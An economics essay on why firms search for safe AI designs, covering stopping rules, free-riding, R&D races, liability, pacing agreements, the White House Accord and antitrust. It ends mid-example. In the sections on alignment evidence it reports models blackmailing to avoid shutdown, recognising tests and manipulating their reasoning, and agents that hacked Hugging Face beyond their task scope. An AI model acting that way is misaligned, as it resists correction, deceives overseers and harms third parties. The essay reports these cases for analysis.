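If a firm doesn't know a safe way to build its product, it can pay for research into a new design. The research may fail because the firm looked in the wrong places or because no safe design exists, and the firm can't tell which from a failed attempt. Each failure should make the firm more pessimistic about finding one, and at some point it will give up.

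### When to give up

Suppose a firm believes there is a 40 percent chance that a safe design exists. If one exists, each round of research has a 20 percent chance of finding it. A round costs $1 million, and the design would be worth $20 million to the firm.

If p is the firm's current belief that the design exists, another round brings an expected return of

p × 0.2 × $20 million = p × $4 million.

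This is more than the $1 million cost as long as p is above 25 percent. The firm needs to look only one round ahead, because a failure always makes the next round less attractive. After a failed round, Bayes' rule gives

new p = 0.8p/(1 − 0.2p).

| Failures so far | Belief that a safe design exists | Expected return on the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | $1.60 million |
| 1 | 34.8% | $1.39 million |
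| 2 | 29.9% | $1.20 million |
| 3 | 25.4% | $1.02 million |
| 4 | 21.4% | $0.86 million |

The firm stops after four failures. Before it starts, there is a 24 percent chance that it will find a safe design, a 16 percent chance that it will give up even though one exists, and a 60 percent chance that no safe design exists.

If the firm captures only half the value, $10 million, its belief would have to exceed 50 percent to justify a round, so it never starts. If the value doubles to $40 million, the firm continues until its belief falls below 12.5 percent, which happens after seven failures, and its chance of finding a safe design rises to 32 percent. Halving the cost of a round would extend the search by the same amount.

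### What a safe design is worth to the firm

The value of a safe design to a firm is the profit it would earn with the design minus the profit without it. Buyers, courts and legislators can change either figure. In the table, a safe product would earn $40 million. An unsafe one would earn $30 million before damages and cause an expected $30 million of harm to outsiders.

| Situation | Profit from a safe product | Profit from an unsafe product | Value of a safe design | Failures before the firm stops |
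|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $40 million | $30 million | $10 million | It never starts |
| The firm pays for a third of the harm | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | 4 |
| The same, and buyers pay $10 million more for safety | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million | 6 |
| The firm pays for all the harm | $40 million | nothing | $40 million | 7 |
| Only safe products may be sold | $40 million | nothing | $40 million | 7 |

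A firm that can profit from selling an unsafe product may therefore never start searching for a safe one. A growing market doesn't help if it raises the profit from safe and unsafe products equally. Full liability works as well as a ban in this example, but if the firm's limited assets kept its expected payments to $10 million, it would stop searching after four failures.

A ban on unsafe products leads to more research but is expensive for the firm. The firm expects to earn $6.9 million under the ban, compared with about $21 million, mostly from selling unsafe products, when it is liable for a third of the harm. But a ban has no effect on research if the firm is too pessimistic. A firm that saw only a 10 percent chance that a safe design exists would do no research and leave the market. Laws that require technology that hasn't been invented yet therefore depend on firms being more optimistic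 than this.

Rules also affect whether firms want to learn how dangerous their products are. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harm. The product is hard to change, and the regulator can act only once it is on the market. Suppose the product would earn $50 million, and the regulator would ban it if its harm remained unknown. If the firm can show that the harm is $20 million and pay an equal fine, it keeps $30 million, so it has a reason to investigate. It has no such reason if the fine equals the whole profit, or if the regulator would allow the product anyway and fine the firm only for harm that was discovered.

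Figueroa and colleagues find that the rules that lead to the best decisions after a product's release remove the firm's reason to investigate beforehand. They suggest that regulators who find a technology hard to assess should ban products whose harm remains unknown and be lenient with firms that reveal harm themselves.

### Rivals who can use the same discovery

When several firms could use a safe design, each may wait for another to pay for the research. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) provides the standard analysis. In its model, each player divides its effort between an activity with a known return and a risky one that either works for everyone or for no one. Players see each other's results, and the first success proves that the risky activity works. One example in the paper is oil companies deciding whether to explore a new site.

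Firms that choose their effort independently and all behave alike stop researching an approach when their belief that it works falls to the level at which a lone firm would stop. Adding firms therefore doesn't increase total research. Suppose a working approach to safety would earn a firm four times as much as its ordinary work and would take a lone firm ten years on average to produce a first success. Suppose also that firms discount the future at 10 percent a year and start out believing there is a 40 percent chance that the approach works.

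Under Keller and colleagues' formulas, a lone firm gives up when its belief that the approach works falls to 14 percent, while four firms maximising their joint profit would continue until it fell to 6 percent. If the approach does work, four cooperating firms discover this 90 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for four independent firms. The independent firms also take longer, because each holds back some effort in the hope that the others will succeed.

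Taking turns helps, and the firms learn faster the more equally they share the work once it becomes costly. If they alternate in ever smaller steps, so that no firm is the last to contribute, their total research can come close to the best amount, though they still do it too slowly.

A firm may also do research partly to encourage other firms to do more of their own. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) discusses this "encouragement effect", which Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris described in 1999. The effect is absent when the first success resolves all the uncertainty, because the firm that succeeded then has nothing more to learn from the others. With AI, one good result seldom proves that a method will work on later models, so a firm that publishes the result may benefit from its rivals' further tests.

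Patents and secrecy reduce free-riding by letting the finder keep the gains. Suppose two firms have the same costs and beliefs as the firm in the opening example, and a safe design is worth $40 million to them in total. If they share any discovery, each gets $20 million, and neither will pay for another round by itself after four failures. If the finder gets a patent worth the whole $40 million, both search at once, and each gives up after four rounds. In the table, the firms are assumed to try different ideas and see each other's failures.

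| Arrangement | Failed attempts before they stop | Chance of finding a safe design | Combined expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared discovery, each firm decides alone | 4 | 24% | $5.9 million |
| Patent for the finder | 8 | 33% | $6.7 million |
| Joint research | 7 | 32% | $6.9 million |

The patent race does nearly as well as joint research here, but the numbers overstate how well it would work. If the firms kept their work secret and tried the same ideas, eight attempts would be no more likely to find a safe design than four. The loser might also go on selling an unsafe product because it couldn't use the safe design. Licensing would solve that problem if the firms could agree on a price. A short patent is a compromise, since it rewards the finder and lets everyone use the design once it expires.

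### Research races that may be impossible to win

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studies a research race between firms that don't know how hard the project is. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm is less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it thought.

Suppose the firm in the opening example has given up after four failures, believing there is only a 21 percent chance that a safe design exists. It then learns that a rival has made a partial breakthrough that would be possible only if a safe design exists, so its belief rises to 100 percent. Because the rival is ahead, the firm now has only an 8 percent chance per round of finding the design first. But a round still returns $1.6 million on average and costs $1 million, so the firm resumes its search.

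Choi suggests that this may be why firms sometimes shelve innovations, because using one would show rivals that the project is feasible. In safety research, keeping a discovery quiet is harmful if other firms then abandon a promising approach.

A crowded race can also end sooner. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) find that firms become more pessimistic as time passes without success, cut their research and may leave the race. At any given level of optimism, more competitors tend to make each firm work harder, but failures also accumulate faster. If five firms each tried a different idea in the first year and all failed, their belief that a safe design exists would fall from 40 to 18 percent. A lone firm making one attempt a year would take five years to become that pessimistic.

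### Choosing between two technologies

Researchers can also turn to a different technology instead of trying to fix the existing one. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) asks how society should divide its scientists between two technologies, A and B, when either might be harmful. In the model, different industries prefer different technologies. Research makes a technology more useful but doesn't reduce its harm, and people learn about the harm by using it.

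Suppose each advance adds 10 to a technology's benefit, and a harmful technology causes damage of 15. A technology known to be harmful is then worth using only after two advances, when its benefit of 20 exceeds the damage.

Now suppose A has advanced once and proved harmful, while B hasn't advanced. Another advance would make A worth 5. A first advance would make B worth 10 minus its expected damage. If B has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, it would be worth 7, so more of the scientists should work on B. If the chance is 40 percent, B would be worth only 4, and more of them should work on A even though it is known to be harmful, which Gans calls "doubling down".

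Markets tend to put too many scientists on the leading technology because scientists compare the average rewards in the two fields and ignore how their own move affects each field's chance of success. This can make a lead hard to reverse. Gans gives the example of light-water nuclear reactors, which became dominant after the US Navy chose them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer at first.

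In this model, a ban on research into a harmful technology does worse than a ban on its use, because people keep using the existing harmful version. A tax on the harmful technology does at least as well as a ban on its use, and liability does at least as well as the tax. Liability also makes firms consider harm that nobody has yet confirmed, whereas Gans assumes that the government can tax only known harm.

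This ranking depends on the harm being moderate. If the damage were 25 instead of 15, even two advances wouldn't make a harmful technology worth using, and the case for a ban would be stronger. Doubling down also fails if the damage grows in proportion to the benefit, because further progress then can't turn a net loss into a gain. This may well be true of AI, since a more capable model can usually do more damage if something goes wrong.

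### Evidence that AI safety methods work

Much of the search for a safe AI design is research on alignment, which aims to make models act as people intend. Janků, Reddel and colleagues wrote *We have no science of safe AI* when GPT-4 was one of the leading models. They called safe AI an unsolved scientific problem and said that existing methods often suppressed dangerous abilities without removing them. Results from 2025 and 2026 are more encouraging, at least for failures that researchers can recognise and measure.

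Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, made the optimistic case in early 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. His main evidence is automated audits, in which one AI model tries to make another misbehave and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Fairly simple changes to the training data almost eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

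Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and as with other tests, a model may recognise them. But when Anthropic removed training data that had made one model better at recognising tests, the model became less aware of being tested and behaved better. This suggests that most of the measured improvement was real, at least for Anthropic's models.

AI is also making the search cheaper. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which nine AI agents tried to train a model without correct answers. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, their best method scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 matches a model trained on correct answers. In an August study, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known alignment failures, and they found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap in safety, while human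 researchers closed 20 percent.

The comparison with people was not entirely fair, because the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each. But Anthropic also found that the agents' best methods worked on tests they hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. If AI cut the cost of a round in the opening example from $1 million to $100,000, the firm would continue through 15 failures instead of four. Its chance of finding a safe design, if one exists, would rise from 59 to 96 percent.

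That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* objects that research by copies of a few similar models will contain similar mistakes, with no independent researchers to catch them. Fifteen attempts that share the same mistake might be worth little more than one.

Some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funding agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8 percent, down from an earlier estimate of 40–50 percent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety research job because current methods seemed likely to be enough. Two reasons for such optimism are that models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, and that progress has been gradual enough for developers to correct their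 mistakes.

### What remains unsolved

Despite this optimism, Leike considers alignment an unsolved problem for models far more capable than people. Most present methods rely on people being able to read and understand what models do, as they still can with current models. Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks whose results are hard to judge. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay originally written for Anthropic's staff, likewise calls alignment hard and unsolved while describing most current models as fairly well aligned.

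Leike's plan is to build an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research and have it work on the harder problem. The plan can succeed only if a safe design exists, because it assumes that people could find one themselves given enough time.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *An Alien Mind* that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI has mainly checked its alignment methods by reading the reasoning that models write down before they answer. This is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning.

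Failures in real use support this caution by showing that good behaviour in one setting does not always carry over to another. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of their task but continued. According to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits that their training should have taught them.

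Safety methods may also improve too slowly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a model makes half as many dangerous errors as the previous one but each does ten times the damage, the expected harm is five times higher. A design that was safe enough for the earlier model would no longer be adequate, and firms would have to search for a new one.

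Safety research may in turn depend on more capable models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons: researchers need to study such models and can use them to help with the research. Suppose the firm in the opening example had only a 10 percent chance of success per round with current models and 20 percent with stronger ones. It would do no safety research until it had the stronger models. The paper presents this dependence on stronger models as an argument that supporters of a race might use, but concludes that racing would make safety research less effective. Stronger models help only if developers leave enough time to do the research before using them.

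### Limits on proving that AI is safe

Some computer scientists argue that no amount of research can solve the problem in general. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify highly expressive AI systems in every case, without errors and within a practical amount of time. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and calls a safety-critical AI system a logical impossibility.

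These impossibility results are about what can be proved, and a design can be safe even if no one can prove it. They also tend to concern the hardest cases. Similarly, no procedure can check every computer program for errors, but engineers can write particular programs that are easy to check. Großmann argues that alignment isn't solvable in general but accepts that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable. A safe design also only needs to keep the risk acceptably low. The impossibility results therefore leave open the possibility that a safe design exists, but they make it less likely that a single test could determine whether any given AI system is safe.

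If tests are imperfect, a firm may also believe it has found a safe design when it hasn't. Suppose that in the opening example, a round that finds no safe design still has a 5 percent chance of producing an unsafe one that passes the firm's tests. A design that passes in the first round then has a 63 percent chance of being safe. In the fourth round, when the firm has more reason to doubt that a safe design exists, that chance is 52 percent. A false discovery is as profitable as a real one until the harm appears, so the firm may not look very hard for the mistake.

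Großmann raises a different objection, that well-aligned systems can still do harm together. For example, many AI agents might each follow their users' instructions and still produce a bad result by competing. People's values also change, partly because of AI, so a design that satisfies them today may not later. These are good reasons to keep monitoring a system after release, but they don't make it pointless to reduce the risk from each model.

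The evidence supports a fairly high chance of finding remedies for known failures in models that people can still supervise, but it is much less informative about models they can't. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI quoted by Transformer, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, similarly thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. If they are right, the main obstacle is that a safe design is worth too little to the firms that would have to look for it.

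### If no safe design exists

If no safe design exists, more research can't make the product safe. The remaining choices are to accept the risk, restrict the product's use or not build it. But nobody will know for certain that the search is hopeless, because failures never reduce the estimated probability that a safe design exists to zero. In the opening example, that probability would still be 0.8 percent after 20 failures.

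A ban matters most when research fails, because a firm that gives up the search may otherwise still sell the unsafe product. With liability for a third of the harm, the firm in the earlier table fails to find a safe design 76 percent of the time and then earns $20 million from unsafe sales. Under a ban, it fails 68 percent of the time and then sells nothing.

Accepting the risk makes sense if the benefits exceed all the harm, including harm to outsiders. Restricting use can be better than selling freely or not selling at all. Suppose selling the unsafe product to everyone brings $30 million of benefits and does $30 million of harm, but carefully chosen customers account for $12 million of the benefits and only $4 million of the harm. Selling to everyone produces no net gain, while selling only to those customers produces a net gain of $8 million.

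Developers already use restrictions when they can't show that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards work only if the danger depends on how people use the model. If a developer could lose control of a model during training, restricting customers' access would come too late.

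*The Alignment Trap* proposes limiting AI systems to a level of capability at which people can still check their safety. Developers could still build AI within the limit, and could raise it if methods of checking improved. But a developer that stopped at the limit would give up the profits from stronger models, and its rivals might build them anyway.

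## Voluntary restraint among rivals

A developer that stops at a safe level of capability may lose customers to rivals that carry on. It would lose much less if they stopped too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. An open letter from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies also urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

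The usual objection to voluntary restraint is that a firm that slows down only lets a rival press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this is true for two firms that care only about profit.

### A safety threshold that rises over time

In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

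Until then, a firm's profit is

exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, with capability measured in years of full-speed development. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year. If both pace, staying exactly on the threshold, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. Pacing together thus lowers each firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points compared with racing together. If only one firm paces, its profit shrinks by 10 percent a year, which is 30 points worse than if both raced.

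If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, these two costs are the cutoffs that determine what the firms do. The cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of the threshold. The table gives the value of each course of action to a firm that starts on the threshold, in years of its current profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
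|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 5.0 | Only racing |
| 20% a year | 3.3 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 40% a year | 2.0 | 5.0 | Only pacing |

If the risk of disaster is 5 percent a year, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing, so no agreement to pace would last. The chance of a disaster within ten years is then 39 percent. The firms accept this risk because they consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that any concern for other people's losses would make pacing easier to sustain.

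At 20 percent, both firms would rather pace together, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up with 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Pacing lasts if each firm expects that racing even briefly would make the other race from then on. At 40 percent, a leader benefits from slowing down even if its rival never does.

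A more dangerous technology therefore makes these firms more careful. In Tan's model of deployment, the size of the disaster made no difference because each player was sure the other would go ahead. Here, a firm can respond when it sees its rival slow down.

Pacing is easiest to start before any firm has gone far past the threshold. If the firms in the middle row are already more than about ten months of full-speed development past it, they keep racing. Returning to safety would take a pause of over a year and a half, with the hazard continuing throughout, and they would rather have the growth. A firm that is well ahead of its rival may also prefer to keep its lead.

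Faster progress in safety research also helps. If the threshold rose at 90 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall from 10 and 30 percent to 2 and 6 percent, because the firms would give up little growth by staying at the threshold. But in the model the threshold rises by itself and the firms always know where it is, while real developers have to pay for safety research and can't be sure what level of capability it makes safe.

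Cooperation between the firms can endanger everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle region, which includes the 20 percent case, two firms can earn more than they would from pacing if they make arrangements that depend on past behaviour. One firm gets a turn at risky development in return for letting the other have a turn later, and the public bears the hazard that pacing would have avoided.

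### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Developers often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

With the same numbers as before, the longest lag at which pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard.

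| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Pacing never lasts |
| 12% a year | 6 months |
| 15% a year | 15 months |
| 20% a year | 35 months |
| 30% a year or more | Any lag |

Firms that wanted to pace would thus gain from showing each other their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. This version of the model assumes that a system creates neither profit nor danger before deployment. That is doubtful for AI, because developers use unreleased models in their own work, where the models can do harm.

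### Racing in 18 months or pacing over 69

The prospects for voluntary restraint are bleaker in Gan's model of three developers. The scenario starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share for the whole period. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all three.

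| Case | Share for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

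The common rule is the single share that maximises the three firms' joint value. To explain why they race so much faster, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a firm will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction only has to exceed the monthly discount rate r, which is 0.25 percent. For a racing firm it has to exceed

N·r + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of firms, κ measures how much a head start improves a firm's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three firms, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is 8.3 percent. The first term, 0.75 percent, is three times the discount rate because a firm counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. A one-year lead over two equal rivals raises a firm's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent, so a firm loses a lot by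 giving up a month.

The two causes reinforce each other. Removing either one cuts research to a few percent of computing power or less, so a race in which research uses 50 percent requires both. The share of blame that Gan assigns to the contest therefore depends on which cause is removed first.

A rule that leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research still allows substantial research eventually, because in this scenario computing power doubles every six months whatever the firms do. After 69 months the firms have nearly 2,900 times their initial computing power, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times what a racing firm first used for research. If investors put less money into chips because new models arrived more slowly, the slow path would take even longer.

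### Restraint by one firm

If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the limit bound all three. A milder cut by one firm achieves only a slightly larger share of what a common limit would. If one firm cuts to 10 percent, its rivals slow to 46 percent and the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three cut to 10 percent.

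In Gan's model, rivals respond to one firm's restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to the rest of the business. If the prize is small, a little restraint by one firm makes the others speed up.

A pledge by all three firms to keep to the common share would also fail, since each would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that pacing can last without a law. The results differ mostly because of what firms can do after someone breaks the pledge. Gan's firms choose once, so they can't reward a rival for holding back or punish one for speeding up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can change course at any time. Real developers can also change course, but they see each other's work late and incompletely, and there are more than two of them. Voluntary pacing is therefore more plausible for them than in Gan's model, but harder than in the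 basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's.

### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that firms would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately. All of them would then work from the same knowledge, so no firm could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The second cause of racing would disappear too. With three firms, extra research by one of them would speed up its own arrival date only a third as much as before, because the firm would be one of three contributors to shared progress. The research would still add as much hazard to the total, so the firm would face the same trade-off between speed and danger as the industry as a whole.

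The result holds only if developers publish everything immediately. A developer that published six months late would keep a six-month head start, and one that held back its best ideas would again have a private reason to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, and the model leaves those rivals out. The findings could reach less careful developers anywhere, so a policy that reduces the pressure to race among three firms might lead a fourth to join.

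### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's inputs describe a scenario and were not measured. The figures of 18 months and 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed other inputs, such as the size of the prize, and fitted the rest. The table compares the baseline with some of Gan's variations.

| Change to the inputs | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
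|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| The prize is a quarter of the industry's value, not half | 8% | 49% | 6% |
| The prize is three-quarters of the value | 95% | 81% | 6% |
| Safety research is a quarter less productive | 95% | 89% | 7% |
| Safety research is twice as productive | 95% | 44% | 4% |
| A full-speed race carries a 25% risk | 50% (imposed) | 25% | 4% |
| A full-speed race takes 36 months | 50% (imposed) | 75% | 4% |

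A common rule is much safer than a race in every row, but this result depends largely on the assumption that safety knowledge builds up with time. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. If time brought no safety knowledge, a delay would only prolong the danger, and neither racing firms nor firms under a common rule would slow down. Gan derived the 36 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgement about what a strict safety regime could achieve, so it is no more certain than the other inputs.

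The risk under racing varies far more, from 25 to 89 percent. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value cuts research from 50 to 8 percent. More productive safety research makes firms race faster, which in Gan's calculations offsets between a quarter and a third of the added safety.

If a full-speed race takes less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12 percent, the model can't explain why firms would put half their computing power into research, however strong the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent, and argues that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much higher. The gap between 18 and 69 months is best read as an illustration. The finding about restraint by a single firm is firmer because it rests on the structure of the model,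 in which that firm's rivals still want the prize and ignore most of the hazard they create.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The text asks each company for four layers of control:

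1. Internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including where they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agree to "meet regularly to establish standards". They say they are "committed to doing this" and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord sets no penalties, doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, and doesn't require anyone to publish audit results.

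Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that reducing the harm from AI requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race.

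Gan's model supports Pascal's view of the race. Because the accord leaves each firm free to choose its speed, a firm gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still lead firms to do more safety work. If every firm raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the firms would also move more of their computing power into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. The accord asks for far less than a fivefold increase in safety work, so 54 percent is an optimistic estimate of the risk under the accord in this scenario.

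The accord could affect speed in a way that Gan's model excludes. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on this kind of mutual monitoring, because a firm holds back only if it expects to find out when its rival doesn't. An external evaluator who told every signatory how capable each company's unreleased models were would shorten the time a firm could race before its rivals noticed. But under the accord the evaluator's findings go to the company's own board and not to its rivals, so they don't help the companies police each other.

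### Protection for incumbents

Some critics of pacing think it would mainly help the firms that propose it. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz that government intervention could protect incumbent firms and their profits. Horowitz invests in technology companies, including possible challengers to the incumbents, but the warning could still be right.

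The models partly support the warning. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a 20 percent hazard, pacing is worth 50 percent more to each firm than racing in the middle region. Leading firms could therefore support pacing out of self-interest rather than public spirit. Their support still does not prove a scheme against competitors, since the whole gain comes from avoiding a disaster.

Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on how it treats firms that are behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits or stays on the threshold. A common limit on every firm's research share, as in Gan's model, would leave the firms in their existing order, and a newcomer would have to keep to the same share with less computing power. The critics' objection therefore applies less to a cap on the capability of the strongest models than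 to a cap on everyone's research, provided that the cost of proving a model safe doesn't keep small firms out.

Neither model includes entry by new firms. If the leaders held back and a new developer overtook them, they would lose their position without making anyone safer. The leaders therefore have selfish and unselfish reasons to want any pacing agreement to bind newcomers, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart.

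### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, which is what an agreement to develop AI more slowly would do. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case, even one they would win, may deter AI companies from working together on safety. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what cooperation the law permits.

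According to Felstead, companies could cooperate by testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses to one another, exchanging alignment methods, pooling computing power for safety work, setting common standards, or agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. The main antitrust concerns are limits on output, price fixing, dividing up the market and exchanging commercially sensitive information.

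These concerns apply more to some forms of cooperation than to others. Testing a rival's model for dangerous behaviour takes nothing away from customers. A joint pause would make customers wait for a better product, as they would if manufacturers agreed to hold back a new line. It would therefore carry the most legal risk, although it would also do the most to reduce the pressure to race. Sharing information falls in between. News of an accident helps other firms avoid a similar one, but a report on a company's next model could help rivals coordinate their prices and release dates.

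US law already distinguishes between such cases to some extent. Gan notes that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason". They weigh the cooperation's benefits against its damage to competition, whereas they condemn price-fixing cartels outright. Gan suggests treating limits on research speed and safety standards differently from agreements on price or output, but adds that the paper's economic model doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless. In that model, a common rule moves computing power from research to customers, who get more service from existing AI models but wait longer for better ones. Whether customers gain overall depends on prices and demand, which the economic model leaves out.

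According to Gan, the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the regular meetings promised in the White House Accord may also raise antitrust concerns, although the commitments are about safety controls rather than speed. The government's signature on the accord may reassure the companies, but a statement from one administration wouldn't necessarily bind the next or stop a private lawsuit.

Companies have cooperated despite the legal uncertainty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that funds independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information, though Felstead found few public details of how the sharing works. That year Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. Antitrust law evidently doesn't prevent these milder forms of cooperation.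 It may be a real obstacle to a joint pause, but a firm that doesn't want to slow down could also use it as an excuse.

### Safety warnings that speed up a rival

Openness between rivals can also speed up a race. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders repair their systems. Competitors also learned from the announcement what Anthropic had built. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer facing this problem.

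A developer finds evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publishing it warns defenders, who can then reduce the danger. The warning gives no direct information about the developer's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind. The rival then decides whether to make its next investment sooner.

Suppose accelerating is worth $100 million to the rival if the developer has an advanced model and $20 million if it doesn't. Accelerating costs the rival $60 million, including the added risk from a danger it now knows is real. The rival will accelerate if it thinks the developer is more than 50 percent likely to have an advanced model. Seventy percent of dangerous findings come from advanced projects, so if developers published every finding, the rival would accelerate whenever it saw a dangerous one.

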